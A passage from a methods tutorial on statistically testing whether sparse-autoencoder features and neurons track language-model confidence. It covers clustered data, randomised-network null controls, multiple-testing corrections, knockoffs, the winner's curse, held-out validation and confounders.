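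The formula can understate the inflation. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, simulated about 100,000 observations in 100 clusters, with both within-cluster correlations at 0.001. The formula gives essentially no inflation for these values, but the standard error was 0.100 when it allowed for clusters and 0.004 when it didn't. The two differed because the effect was positive in half of the clusters and negative in the other half. A feature associated with high entropy in some documents and low entropy in others could produce the same pattern. Abadie and colleagues add that the larger standard error is appropriate only if the clusters are themselves a sample from a bigger population. The documents in a feature study are nearly always such a sample.

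Ignoring clusters can also make a test too conservative. If researchers subtract each document's average activation, only variation within documents remains. In a simulation in *When Does Heteroskedasticity Matter?* (2026), the true variance for a variable of this kind was 0.23 times the naive estimate, compared with 7.94 times for a variable that was constant within clusters.

### Shuffling and resampling whole documents

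The simplest remedy is to make the document or question the unit of analysis. In a permutation test, researchers pair each document's whole sequence of activations with the whole sequence of confidence values from another document of the same length. For a confidence interval, they can bootstrap by drawing 100 documents with replacement from the original 100, recomputing r from all their tokens together, and repeating this a few thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the resulting r values is the interval.

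In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) combined token entropy and five other measures into one score per question, then resampled 50 questions 1,000 times. One model's mean score was 1.87, with an interval from 1.32 to 2.45. They did not refit the adjustment for text length in each resample, so the interval omits the uncertainty in that adjustment.

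Several answers to the same prompt also form a cluster. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* samples 50 answers to each of eight main questions but uses the prompt as the unit of analysis, because treating the answers as independent would inflate the sample size. By the same reasoning, a test of Chen and colleagues' neuron counts greatly overstates the evidence if it treats each text chunk as independent, because many chunks come from the same problem.

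The correction matters more in some cases than in others. *TokEval* (2026), which relates properties of tokenizers to model performance, corrected for having several data points from the same tokenizer. This changed the significance of only one of 18 results, but that result's p-value rose from 0.00026 to 0.063.

Researchers can also shuffle only within clusters, to test whether a correlation holds inside them. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.84 between one measure of language models' internal representations and their performance across languages. Shuffling freely among the 21 models gave p = 0.0001, but shuffling only among models of the same family gave p = 0.405, so the correlation may come mainly from differences between families. Low statistical power does not fully explain the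 change, because another measure still had p = 0.014 under the same restriction. For a feature, shuffling confidence values within each document tests whether the feature follows confidence from token to token, and not just from easy documents to hard ones. Even this test can be too lenient, because neighbouring tokens are especially alike.

None of these methods works well with very few clusters. Cameron and Miller put the threshold for too few at 20 to 50 clusters, depending on the data. *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?* (MacKinnon, 2026) concludes that no available method is reliable in every case. Adding documents generally helps more than adding tokens from the same documents.

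### Small effects in large samples

Even when the inputs are independent, a statistically significant correlation can be too small to matter. With 100,000 independent inputs, r = 0.01 gives t = 3.16 and p = 0.0016, but the activation accounts for only 0.01 per cent of the variance in confidence. Any correlation beyond ±0.0062 would be significant at the 5 per cent level at this sample size. The 95 per cent confidence interval, from about 0.004 to 0.016, is more informative than the p-value because it rules out any correlation large enough to be useful for predicting confidence across all inputs.

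A sparse feature can correlate weakly with entropy overall even if entropy is much higher when the feature is active. Suppose a feature is active on 10 of 100,000 inputs, always at the same strength, and entropy on those 10 is a full standard deviation above average. Pearson's r is only 0.01. The feature explains almost nothing about entropy in general because it is almost never active, but it could still be a useful warning when it is. Reporting the difference in mean entropy between active and inactive inputs, along with the number of active inputs, would show this.

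### Randomly initialised networks

So far the null hypothesis has been that activation and confidence are unrelated. Rejecting it may show very little, since even an untrained network can carry information about its input.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the large number of regions tested. The paper describes a similar experiment on a language model, using a copy of BERT, an older text-reading transformer, with random, untrained weights. The experiment ran the model on 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over the tokens and computed the main directions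 of variation in each layer. A number of these directions correlated with whether the review was positive or negative at p < 0.05. The analysis deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and according to the paper, the individual correlations would probably not survive such a correction. A simple probe trained on the same activations also had above-chance accuracy.

Results are harder to judge when they are clearly better than chance but no better than an untrained network would achieve. The paper proposes comparing the trained network with B copies whose weights are random. Researchers apply the same analysis to every copy, count the number h that do at least as well as the trained network, and compute the p-value as before, (h + 1)/(B + 1). Twenty copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05 if none of them does as well as the trained network.

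In a test with 1,000 film-review sentences and 100 randomised copies of BERT, probes on every layer of the trained model predicted sentiment much better than guessing. No layer was significantly better than the randomised copies, although the later layers showed an upward trend. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the randomised copies. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M, a small language model. Here the copies kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer, and only the later blocks were randomised. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random blocks lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained blocks raised it slightly. The difference was highly significant by the final layers.

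Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can find features that score well on interpretability even in a model with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described what activates each feature, and the researchers measured how well the description predicted the feature's activations. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores for trained and random transformers were close. However, features from random transformers mostly responded to one token or a few at every depth, while those from trained transformers became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports another difference in GPT-2. Feature descriptions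 for a random version also scored high, but the same features did not reappear when the SAEs were retrained from different random starting points.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised parts of the SAE instead of the language model. Fully trained SAEs reconstructed activations significantly better than the partly random ones in all 30 comparisons, but were significantly better at a probing task in only 21 and at an editing task in only 20. Each comparison used three training runs, so the non-significant results are weak evidence that the two kinds of SAE are equally good.

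### Information already present in the input

One objection is that the random BERT's result is not really false. Each word has its own vector even in an untrained network, and averaging those vectors leaves a rough record of which words the text contains. Words like "dreadful" and "superb" are strong clues to a film review's sentiment, so a probe can recover some real information about it. Heap and colleagues similarly suggest that SAEs may faithfully describe how a random network preserves the structure of its input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts the point for parts of speech, noting that much of the information is available in the token embeddings and survives random layers.

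A randomised-network null tests whether training added anything to what the input and the architecture already provide. Shuffling the labels tests only whether there is any association, so the two tests can give different results. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) compared how different networks represent the same words. Every comparison, including those that involved an untrained network, scored higher than all of its shuffled versions.

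For confidence, the natural version of the test takes activations from the randomised copies but keeps the trained model's entropy as the target, because an untrained model's own entropy is of little interest. If the random activations predict the trained model's entropy as well as the trained activations do, the wording of the questions may be enough to explain the correlation. In the earlier example of hard chemistry questions, even a random network's activations can reflect the presence of chemical formulas. Equally good prediction from random activations would not show that the trained model ignores the feature, since the model could well use information that is already present in the words.

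A single feature is hard to test against randomised copies of the model because it has no counterpart in them. One option is to train an SAE on each copy and compare the strongest correlation in each dictionary. For a single coordinate of the residual stream, randomly rotating the whole space provides a null that takes less compute. Rotation keeps all the linear information but mixes the coordinates, so it tests whether that coordinate is more closely related to confidence than an arbitrary direction is.

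### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways an interpretability result can go wrong. Estimation error covers chance variation between samples or training runs, and failure to correct for multiple tests. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the chosen type fits badly, as when a researcher fits a straight line to a feature that is most active at moderate entropy. Non-identifiability, which the paper treats as the deepest problem, means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The last failure is a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim, as when a researcher reports a correlation with entropy as evidence that the feature sets the model's confidence.

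The random BERT result reflects both estimation error and such a mismatch. Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and comparisons with randomised networks expose many mismatches, but neither helps much when several explanations fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, show that estimation error alone can be serious even for methods that intervene on the model. When they resampled the inputs and reran a search for the components responsible for a task, they often got a substantially different set.

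*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) tested how well passing null controls predicts a feature's effects. It trained SAEs on four layers from two Pythia models and assigned each feature the next token that was most over-represented when the feature was active. A feature passed if that token was more than four times as common as usual. All 16 deliberately meaningless candidates, such as random directions and scrambled features, failed.

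Each of the most strongly enriched features was then removed from the residual stream to test whether this worsened predictions of its token more than other predictions. It did for 45 per cent of the 405 features that could be evaluated, compared with 0.5 per cent of control features that were active about as often and as strongly. Enrichment was therefore evidence of a specific effect, but more than half of the enriched features evaluated did not show one in this test.

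The test may have missed the effects of some of those features. In the smaller Pythia model, it detected 90 per cent of directions chosen to influence the token, which suggests reasonable sensitivity, and it supported 40 per cent of features. The corresponding check failed in the larger model, so the test's sensitivity there is unknown. A second test, which switched features on where they were normally inactive, supported 65 per cent of them, and 70 per cent passed at least one of the two tests.

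## Significance across thousands of features and several confidence measures

For a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 24,576 features, a common size for GPT-2, researchers have 24,576 correlations to test for each confidence measure. If no feature were related to confidence, about 1,229 correlations (24,576 × 0.05) would still be significant at the 0.05 level. A screen that finds 1,500 therefore has only about 270 more than expected by chance, and a p-value below 0.05 doesn't show which features those are.

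Correlations among the features don't change the expected number of false positives, but they make the actual number less predictable because near-duplicate features tend to pass or fail together.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

Corrections for multiple tests limit one of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false findings among the features declared significant:

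FDR = E[ V / max(R, 1) ]

Here R is the number of features declared significant, and V is the number of those that are false positives. If no feature has a real association, every discovery is false and the two error rates are equal. Otherwise the FDR is smaller, and a procedure that limits only the FDR can declare more features significant.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level α by the number of tests m, and a result is then significant if its p-value is at or below α/m. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below α no matter how the tests depend on one another.

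Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer significant results. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on. They stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold and count only the results before it as significant.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the FDR to a chosen level q. Researchers again sort the p-values, then find the largest rank k for which

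p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq / m

and declare the k smallest p-values significant. The table applies the three procedures to ten p-values, with both α and q at 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
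| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Without correction, six results are significant. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps five, because the fifth-smallest p-value, 0.024, is below its threshold of 0.025 and no larger p-value meets its own threshold. Bonferroni and Holm both keep two. Holm would have kept a third if the third-smallest p-value had been 0.006, which is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.005 but below Holm's threshold of 0.0063 for that p-value.

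Under Benjamini-Hochberg, a result can be significant without meeting the threshold for its own rank, as long as a larger p-value meets its threshold. If the fourth p-value were 0.021 instead of 0.012, it would exceed its threshold of 0.020 but still be significant, because the fifth passes.

With thousands of features, the Holm and Bonferroni corrections are almost the same. After 307 discoveries among 24,576 features, Holm's threshold is only about 1 per cent higher than Bonferroni's. The Benjamini-Hochberg threshold rises much more with the number of discoveries. If 1,000 features are significant at q = 0.05, it is about 0.002, a thousand times Bonferroni's 0.000002.

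The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and under some kinds of positive dependence, but not under every kind of dependence. SAE features may well break this condition, since some tend to fire together and others tend to exclude each other. A stricter version, the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, allows any dependence by dividing each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. That sum is 2.93 for ten tests, and the procedure keeps only two of the p-values in the table. For 24,576 tests, the sum is about 10.7.

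### Choosing a correction

Bonferroni and Holm suit short lists of planned tests, and claims about a particular feature where a mistake would have serious consequences. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a screen that looks for candidates for further experiments, where a few false leads among many real ones do little harm. It controls the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the average share of false discoveries over repeated screens. An FDR of 5 per cent does not mean that each feature has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and the share of false discoveries in any one screen may be well above 5 per cent.

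Correcting for multiple tests can remove most of the apparent findings. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) tested 60 combinations of prompt edit type and task group for an association with performance. Eleven were significant at 0.05, and two remained significant after Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Chance alone would produce about three of 60, so some of the nine that dropped out are probably real, but it's unclear which. Gong and Wen report the two as confirmatory and the uncorrected patterns as exploratory, which seems a sensible way to include weaker results.

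Researchers also have to decide which tests to correct together. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, applied Benjamini-Hochberg separately within each task when they selected features. This is reasonable if each task is a separate question, but it can mislead if researchers then report only the groups of tests that produced discoveries. Suppose they screen 32 layers separately at a 5 per cent FDR and only one layer has any real association. Each of the other 31 layers has up to a 5 per cent chance of at least one false discovery, so on average one or two of them may produce discoveries, all of them false.

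In a permutation test, the number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be, which becomes a practical problem when testing thousands of features. To meet the Bonferroni threshold for 24,576 tests at the 0.05 level, researchers need at least 491,519 shuffles. With 10,000 shuffles, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can't declare any feature significant unless at least 50 qualify together.

A different use of shuffling avoids this. Researchers shuffle the confidence column, recompute every feature's correlation with that shuffled column, and record only the largest absolute value. They repeat this about 1,000 times. A correlation in the unshuffled data is significant at a family-wise error rate of 5 per cent if its absolute value exceeds 95 per cent of the recorded maxima. Because all features share each shuffle, the method accounts for correlations among them and is less strict than Bonferroni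 when many features are near-duplicates. Very rare features can dominate the maxima because their correlations vary especially widely between shuffles, so rank correlations are often better here.

### A screen of 24,576 features

The GPT-2 analysis by Cho and colleagues shows that a screen can find many significant features but no strong ones. They correlated all 24,576 features of an SAE at layer 6 with labels marking answers as correct or incorrect. After Bonferroni correction, 307 features (about 1.2 per cent) were significant. If the p-values are valid, we would expect at most 0.05 false positives at this threshold, so chance is a very poor explanation for the 307.

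The largest absolute correlation was only 0.238, and much weaker ones could still pass the significance threshold. If the screen used one right and one wrong answer to each of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA and treated the answers as independent, a correlation of about 0.117 would have passed, which explains only 1.4 per cent of the variance.

Cho and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread across many features rather than concentrated in a few. This fits their results, particularly since linear probes explained far more of the variance than any single feature did. But the screen covered one layer of one small model, and for GPT-2 their probes worked best at the last layer. The SAE came from a collection that covers every layer of GPT-2's residual stream, so repeating the screen at the last layer would be a straightforward check.

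The features most strongly associated with wrong answers responded to hedging and abstract concepts, while those associated with right answers responded to names, numbers and specific facts. The models in this study read supplied answers instead of writing their own, so some of these features may reflect how right and wrong answers are worded.

The screen tested features against correctness, so it doesn't show how many track output confidence. On TruthfulQA, correctness and confidence are only loosely related. Cho and colleagues found a mean semantic entropy of 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones, with an AUROC of just 0.58. They also report that probes trained to predict semantic entropy failed to separate correct from incorrect answers. Screening against entropy on the same questions could therefore select largely different features.

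### Knockoffs

Unlike the procedures so far, model-X knockoffs, which Candès and colleagues introduced in 2018, do not require a p-value for each feature. Researchers create an artificial partner for every feature and check whether the real feature predicts the target better than its partner.

The artificial columns, or knockoffs, must satisfy two conditions. Exchanging any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. And once the real features are known, the knockoffs must carry no further information about the target. Researchers meet this second condition by generating the knockoffs without looking at the target. They then fit one model to the real features and the knockoffs together and compare the importance Zⱼ of each feature with the importance Z̃ⱼ of its knockoff:

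Wⱼ = |Zⱼ| − |Z̃ⱼ|

An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W at or below −t is therefore an estimate of how many irrelevant features have W at or above t. Researchers choose the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / max(1, number with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q

and select every feature with Wⱼ ≥ t. The added 1 means that at q = 0.1 the procedure must select at least ten features or none. It is unsuitable for a search that expects to find two or three confidence neurons.

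*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, November 2025) applied knockoffs to SAE features, using the sentiment of 4,096 sentences from film reviews as the target rather than confidence. Enkhbayar took an SAE with 32,768 features at layer 3 of Pythia-70M, kept the 512 features with the highest average activation, and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero. At a target FDR of 10 per cent, the method selected 129 features, each with W of at least 0.158. The selection rule implies that at most 11 features scored below their knockoffs by 0.158 or more.

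The guarantee requires knowing the joint distribution of the features, which is doubtful here. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs as if the features followed a multivariate normal distribution with covariances estimated from the data. But SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of the ten highest-ranked features was active on only 5.2 per cent of inputs. A normal knockoff of such a feature takes continuous values, including negative ones, so swapping the feature with its knockoff visibly changes the distribution. Enkhbayar states in one place that the method does not assume normality, but the abstract rightly mentions the normal approximation. Knockoffs are often fairly robust to such errors, but the 10 per cent figure is not a proven bound for these data.

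Even with a perfect distribution, the 10 per cent limit would apply to the average over repeated studies, so the paper's suggested wording, that at most 10 per cent of the 129 discoveries are false, would be too strong. The paper also suggests that the other 383 features are noise, but the result does not show this. Some may be too weakly related to sentiment for the method to detect. Others may be missed because they are redundant, since a knockoff test checks whether a feature adds information beyond all the other features in the analysis. If two near-duplicates both track entropy, each adds little to the other, and the procedure may miss both, although an ordinary correlation test would probably find them.

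In the knockoff construction Enkhbayar used, near-duplicate features also force every knockoff to be a close copy of its original feature, which makes real associations harder to detect. Keeping only 512 features made the covariances easier to estimate but left 32,256 untested, including nearly all the rare ones. Enkhbayar selected the 512 without using the sentiment labels, so the selection does not undermine the FDR guarantee. Selecting them by their correlation with the target in the same data would have undermined it.

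### Agreement among confidence measures

Researchers often test features against several confidence measures, which multiplies the number of tests. Testing 24,576 features against five measures, for example, requires 122,880 tests. A feature's correlations with top probability, entropy and the logit margin are not three independent confirmations, because all three measures come from the same output distribution for the same inputs. With only two possible answers, each measure determines the other two, and a feature's Spearman correlation with each has the same size whether or not the relation is real. With more answers, the measures can disagree, but they still share much of their chance variation.

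*A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI* (Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues, November 2026) compared 21 numerical summaries of model responses. The responses were short programs, solutions to mathematics problems and answers to medical questions. The researchers looked for pairs of summaries with a Spearman correlation above 0.6 or below −0.6 in every combination of model and task, and sorted those pairs by the likely reason for the correlation.

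Some of the correlations are mathematical identities. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so the two rank responses in opposite order. Mean top probability and the mean probability of the generated tokens are equal if the model always picks its most probable token. Other pairs differ only in whether they use an arithmetic or a geometric mean. Mean entropy falls as mean top probability rises because a distribution with most of its probability on one token must have low entropy.

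Ermilova and colleagues found that responses with high average entropy also had top probabilities that varied more from token to token. The models were apparently confident at some tokens in these responses and unsure at others.

Some summaries of the same distributions, including the highest entropy and the lowest probability at any token, did not correlate strongly and consistently with the rest. A feature that correlates with both the mean and the maximum entropy of a response therefore provides somewhat more varied evidence than one that correlates with two kinds of average. The evidence still comes from the same responses, so an independent replication needs new inputs.

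Agreement among confidence measures is also a poor guide to correctness. None of the summaries had a consistently strong correlation with whether the response was right, though they could be useful in some cases. Mean entropy alone classified medical answers as right or wrong with a balanced accuracy of 0.81 for Qwen3-0.6B, but only 0.50, the level of chance, for Qwen3.5-0.8B.

### Three claims about several measures

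The right test depends on what the researchers want to claim. Suppose a feature has p = 0.04 with each of five confidence measures.

| Claim | Calculation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Associated with at least one measure | smallest p-value times five | 0.20 |
| Associated with every measure | largest p-value | 0.04 |
| Combined evidence, if the measures are independent | Fisher's method | 0.0004 |
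| Combined evidence, if the measures are copies | any one of the p-values | 0.04 |

To claim that a feature is associated with at least one of five confidence measures, researchers have to correct for testing all five. They can use the Bonferroni or Holm correction, although both are stricter than necessary when the measures largely overlap.

Researchers who claim that a feature is associated with every measure need no such correction, but each test must be significant. If the claim is false, at least one measure has no association with the feature, and its test has at most a 5 per cent chance of being significant anyway. This standard is strict in a different way, because it excludes a feature that tracks the number of plausible answers, and hence entropy, but not the gap between the top two answers.

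Five p-values of 0.04 oddly support an association with every measure but not with at least one, because the two tests are sensitive to different patterns. The test for at least one association needs a correction because a single lucky result among five could otherwise pass it. No correction is needed when all five must pass, since one lucky result isn't enough. Researchers need to choose the claim before they see the p-values, because picking whichever test passes would again give them several chances at a significant result.

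Combining the evidence means testing whether the feature is unrelated to all five measures together. Fisher's method adds the logarithms of the p-values:

X = −2 Σ ln pⱼ

If the feature is unrelated to every measure and the k tests are independent, Fisher's statistic X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. Here X = 32.2 with 10 degrees of freedom, which gives a combined p-value of about 0.0004. But if the five measures are copies of one another, there is only one test and the correct p-value is 0.04, so Fisher's method gives a p-value about 100 times too small.

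The error matters even more in a large screen. With five identical measures, an unrelated feature has a 16 per cent chance of a combined p-value below 0.05, so a screen of 24,576 such features would produce about 3,940 false positives instead of 1,229. A Bonferroni correction does not solve the problem. Any feature with a p-value of 0.0109 or less on all five copies would pass, because its combined p-value would be no more than about 0.00000201, just under the corrected threshold of 0.00000203. About 270 unrelated features would pass by chance, although the correction should allow an average of no more than 0.05.

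Real confidence measures are usually correlated, but not perfectly. Stouffer's method, which adds the tests' z-scores, can account for this correlation. Suppose the five associations all point the same way, for instance towards lower confidence. The combined p-value is about 0.013 if every pair of measures has a correlation of 0.6. It rises to about 0.032 if the correlation is 0.9, which is only slightly lower than the p-value from a single measure.

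A permutation test does not require these correlations as input. Researchers keep each input's five confidence values together, pair each set with the activation from a random input, and recompute the combined statistic. This shuffling preserves the dependence among the measures, so if the five measures are copies of one another, the test gives a p-value of about 0.04.

All three claims still need correction across features. For the claim about every measure, researchers can take the largest of each feature's five p-values and apply Benjamini-Hochberg to the resulting 24,576 p-values. Applying it to all 122,880 feature-measure pairs controls the false discovery rate among pairs rather than features. Suppose 100 features have real, significant associations with all five measures, and 25 others each have one false but significant association. Then 25 of the 525 significant pairs are false (4.8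 per cent), but 25 of the 125 features with a significant pair are included only because of a false association (20 per cent).

### Why the strongest feature looks too strong

Correction helps to decide which features are significant, but it does not change their estimated correlations. In a large screen, the highest estimates are usually too high, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Each estimate is the true correlation plus an error, and the features at the top of a ranking tend to be those whose errors happened to raise their estimates.

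Suppose 1,000 features all have a true correlation of 0.10 with entropy, and researchers measure them on 1,000 inputs. If the errors are independent, the highest measured correlation will be about 0.20. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval around that estimate, from about 0.14 to 0.26, excludes the true value. The same feature's correlation would average 0.10 on new inputs. Even if none of 24,576 independent features were related to entropy, the largest absolute correlation measured on 1,000 inputs would typically be about 0.13.

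When researchers report only the features that pass a strict significance threshold, the reported correlations tend to be too high. With 1,000 inputs and 24,576 tests, Bonferroni requires an absolute correlation of about 0.15, so a feature with a true correlation of 0.05 passes only if its measured correlation is at least three times as large. The maximum correlation of 0.238 in the screen by Cho and colleagues is probably somewhat too high for the same reason, which slightly strengthens their case against a single strong feature.

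Scores computed after selection can be especially misleading. Enkhbayar treats a Cohen's d of 1.79 between the W values of selected and rejected features as evidence of a real separation, but the features were selected using those same W values. Comparing the top quarter of a list of normally distributed random numbers with the rest gives a d of about 2.5, even though the numbers contain no signal. The classifier's 77.4 per cent accuracy has a similar weakness, because Enkhbayar measured it on the sentences used to fit the classifier.

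Choosing among combinations of confidence measures can produce the same bias. Ermilova and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict correctness from each of the 32,767 possible combinations of 15 indicators and reported only the best result in each setting, so the reported scores are likely to be somewhat too high. They also argue that their new indicators are valuable because every winning combination included at least one. By my count, though, only 255 of the combinations leave out all seven indicators that draw on the new method, so a combination picked at random would include at least one of the seven more than 99 per cent of the time. Better evidence comes from a separate test on the programming task, where adding the new indicators raised balanced accuracy by 0.01 to 0.02, with p-values below 0.01 after Holm's correction.

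Rare events make the winner's curse worse because estimates based on them are noisy. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* ranked features by how much more often a particular token followed their activations. The top tokens for the twelve features that initially seemed most selective occurred only 3 to 29 times in held-out text, too few to test the features' effects.

### Separate data for discovery and validation

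The usual remedy is to split the inputs into a discovery set and a validation set before looking at any results. Researchers search the discovery set as widely as they like, then fix the candidate features, the layer, the pooling method, the confidence measure and the expected sign of each correlation. They then measure the candidates once on the validation set. Because the validation data played no part in choosing the candidates, selection does not inflate the correlations estimated there.

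Validation also requires much less correction. For 20 candidates, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0025 instead of 0.000002, so with 1,000 validation inputs a correlation of just under 0.10 is enough. However, holding out validation data leaves a smaller discovery set, which may miss weak features. Reporting only the strongest of the 20 validation results also brings back a milder form of the winner's curse, and researchers who revise the candidate list after seeing those results need a third set of data.

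The split has to keep related inputs together. If tokens from one document end up in both parts, a chance pattern in that document can appear in the discovery part and then seem to replicate in the other. Several answers to one question can cause the same problem, so Cho and colleagues kept each question's answers on the same side of every split when they tested their probes.

Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts to choose features and a separate 1,755 to estimate their effects. Because they also used the second set to scale the size of some interventions, they call those comparisons descriptive. They identify which analyses they specified in advance and which they added after seeing the main results. This matters because a data split offers less protection when researchers choose the analysis after seeing the validation data.

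*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used 60 per cent of its 1,200 text sequences to train the SAEs, 20 per cent to score features and 20 per cent to test their effects. In each of the four SAEs, between 605 and 1,453 features exceeded the selection threshold, and the study tested the top 150. All 150 exceeded the threshold on the data used to choose them, which the paper describes as a property of the pipeline and does not count as a result.

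*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), which applies SAEs to a network for particle-physics data, has useful terms for these stages. A feature that ranks highly on the development data is a "candidate". It is "validated" if the association holds on independent data and the feature passes comparisons with others that fire about as often. A validated feature is "causal" only if it also passes intervention tests. By these definitions, the 307 features from the GPT-2 screen are candidates, although they are very unlikely to be products of chance alone.

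Held-out data correct for selection, but not for errors they share with the data used to select the features. If both sets come from the same dataset, a correlation that arises only because one subject has harder questions will appear in both. Validation on a different dataset is a stronger test. Patel and colleagues also saw a sharp drop in their uncertainty-only features after moving one cut-off, which suggests that researchers should vary the definition of confidence as well.

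## Confounding and shared computation

A correlation can remain significant after correction for thousands of tests, recur in new data and still mislead researchers about what a feature does. One reason is confounding, where a third variable influences both the activation and the confidence measure. Another is that the feature may be part of the calculation that produces the confidence measure, so the researcher is correlating a sum with one of its terms.

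### Confounders and partial correlation

In the earlier example of hard chemistry questions, the subject is the confounder. Question difficulty, wording, text length, prompt format and answer letters can also be confounders. If a model is biased towards answer A, it will tend to be more confident when A is correct, so a feature that depends on the position of the correct answer will correlate with confidence.

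Partial correlation estimates how much of a relation remains after adjusting for a confounder. With a for the activation, c for the confidence measure and z for the confounder, it is

r_ac·z = (r_ac − r_az r_cz) / √( (1 − r_az²)(1 − r_cz²) )

The partial correlation equals the correlation between the residuals after fitting a straight line from z to each of the other two variables. Suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.5 with entropy, and both have a correlation of 0.7 with question difficulty (z). The partial correlation is (0.5 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.02. With 10,000 independent questions, the original correlation would remain significant after any standard correction for multiple tests, while the partial correlation would be borderline at the 0.05 level even without a correction.

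Difficulty needs to be measured separately. One option is the share of other models that get the question wrong, which partly agreed with human judgements in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026). In the same study, unstable answers, semantic uncertainty and long solutions were more closely associated with difficulty than token-level uncertainty was. Difficulty therefore probably confounds correlations with semantic entropy more than correlations with token entropy.

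Text length is easy to measure, but its correlation with accuracy is hard to interpret. In *Too long; didn't solve* (2026), accuracy on mathematics problems generally fell as the problems and their solutions got longer. Length itself may cause errors, or complicated problems may just take longer to state. Comparing texts of similar length doesn't settle this, because they can still differ in other ways. *U-Space* (2026) instead kept the question and the model's answer fixed and inserted increasingly long counting sequences before the answer. The uncertainty scores still changed, rising or falling depending on how they combined the tokens. A feature that only tracks length could therefore correlate with such a score, positively or negatively depending on the score's formula.

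When a confounder is categorical, such as subject or prompt template, researchers can compute the correlation separately within each category. This also avoids assuming a linear relation.

### When adjustment goes wrong

Adjustment removes the influence of only the confounders that researchers have measured, and noise in those measurements leaves some of that influence in place. In the example above, suppose only 80 per cent of the variance in the difficulty scores reflects real difficulty. The scores' correlations with activation and entropy fall from 0.7 to 0.63, and the partial correlation between activation and entropy rises from 0.02 to 0.18, although the feature is the same.

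*Beyond Confidence* (2026) used regression to test whether models' ratings of their own confidence, ability and effort predict correct answers after adjusting for length. The coefficients hardly changed when the regression adjusted for response length as well as prompt length. This makes confounding by length less of a concern, but it doesn't address other confounders.

Response length is a riskier variable to adjust for than prompt length, because the model produces the response. If a feature makes the model write longer answers, and longer answers have lower average entropy, then the feature affects confidence through response length. Adjusting for response length would remove the effect researchers are looking for. The same can happen if they adjust for a later-layer feature that the first one acts through.

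Partial correlation cannot be used to distinguish a third variable that is a common cause of a feature and entropy from one that is an intermediate step between them. If the feature and entropy each have a correlation of 0.7 with the third variable, and 0.49 with each other, the partial correlation is zero in both cases.

Adjusting for a third variable can create a correlation if the feature's activation and the confidence measure both influence that variable. For example, if the activation and entropy are uncorrelated but each has a correlation of 0.6 with response length, their partial correlation is −0.56. Variables that are fixed before the model runs, such as the subject, the template and the prompt length, are usually safer to adjust for than anything the model produces.

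### The "keys" feature

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, give an unusually clear example of a single word acting as a confounder. They tested GPT-2 small on 300 short texts. In each text, one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. A program chose the names, places and objects at random. The model was right 239 times and wrong 61 times.

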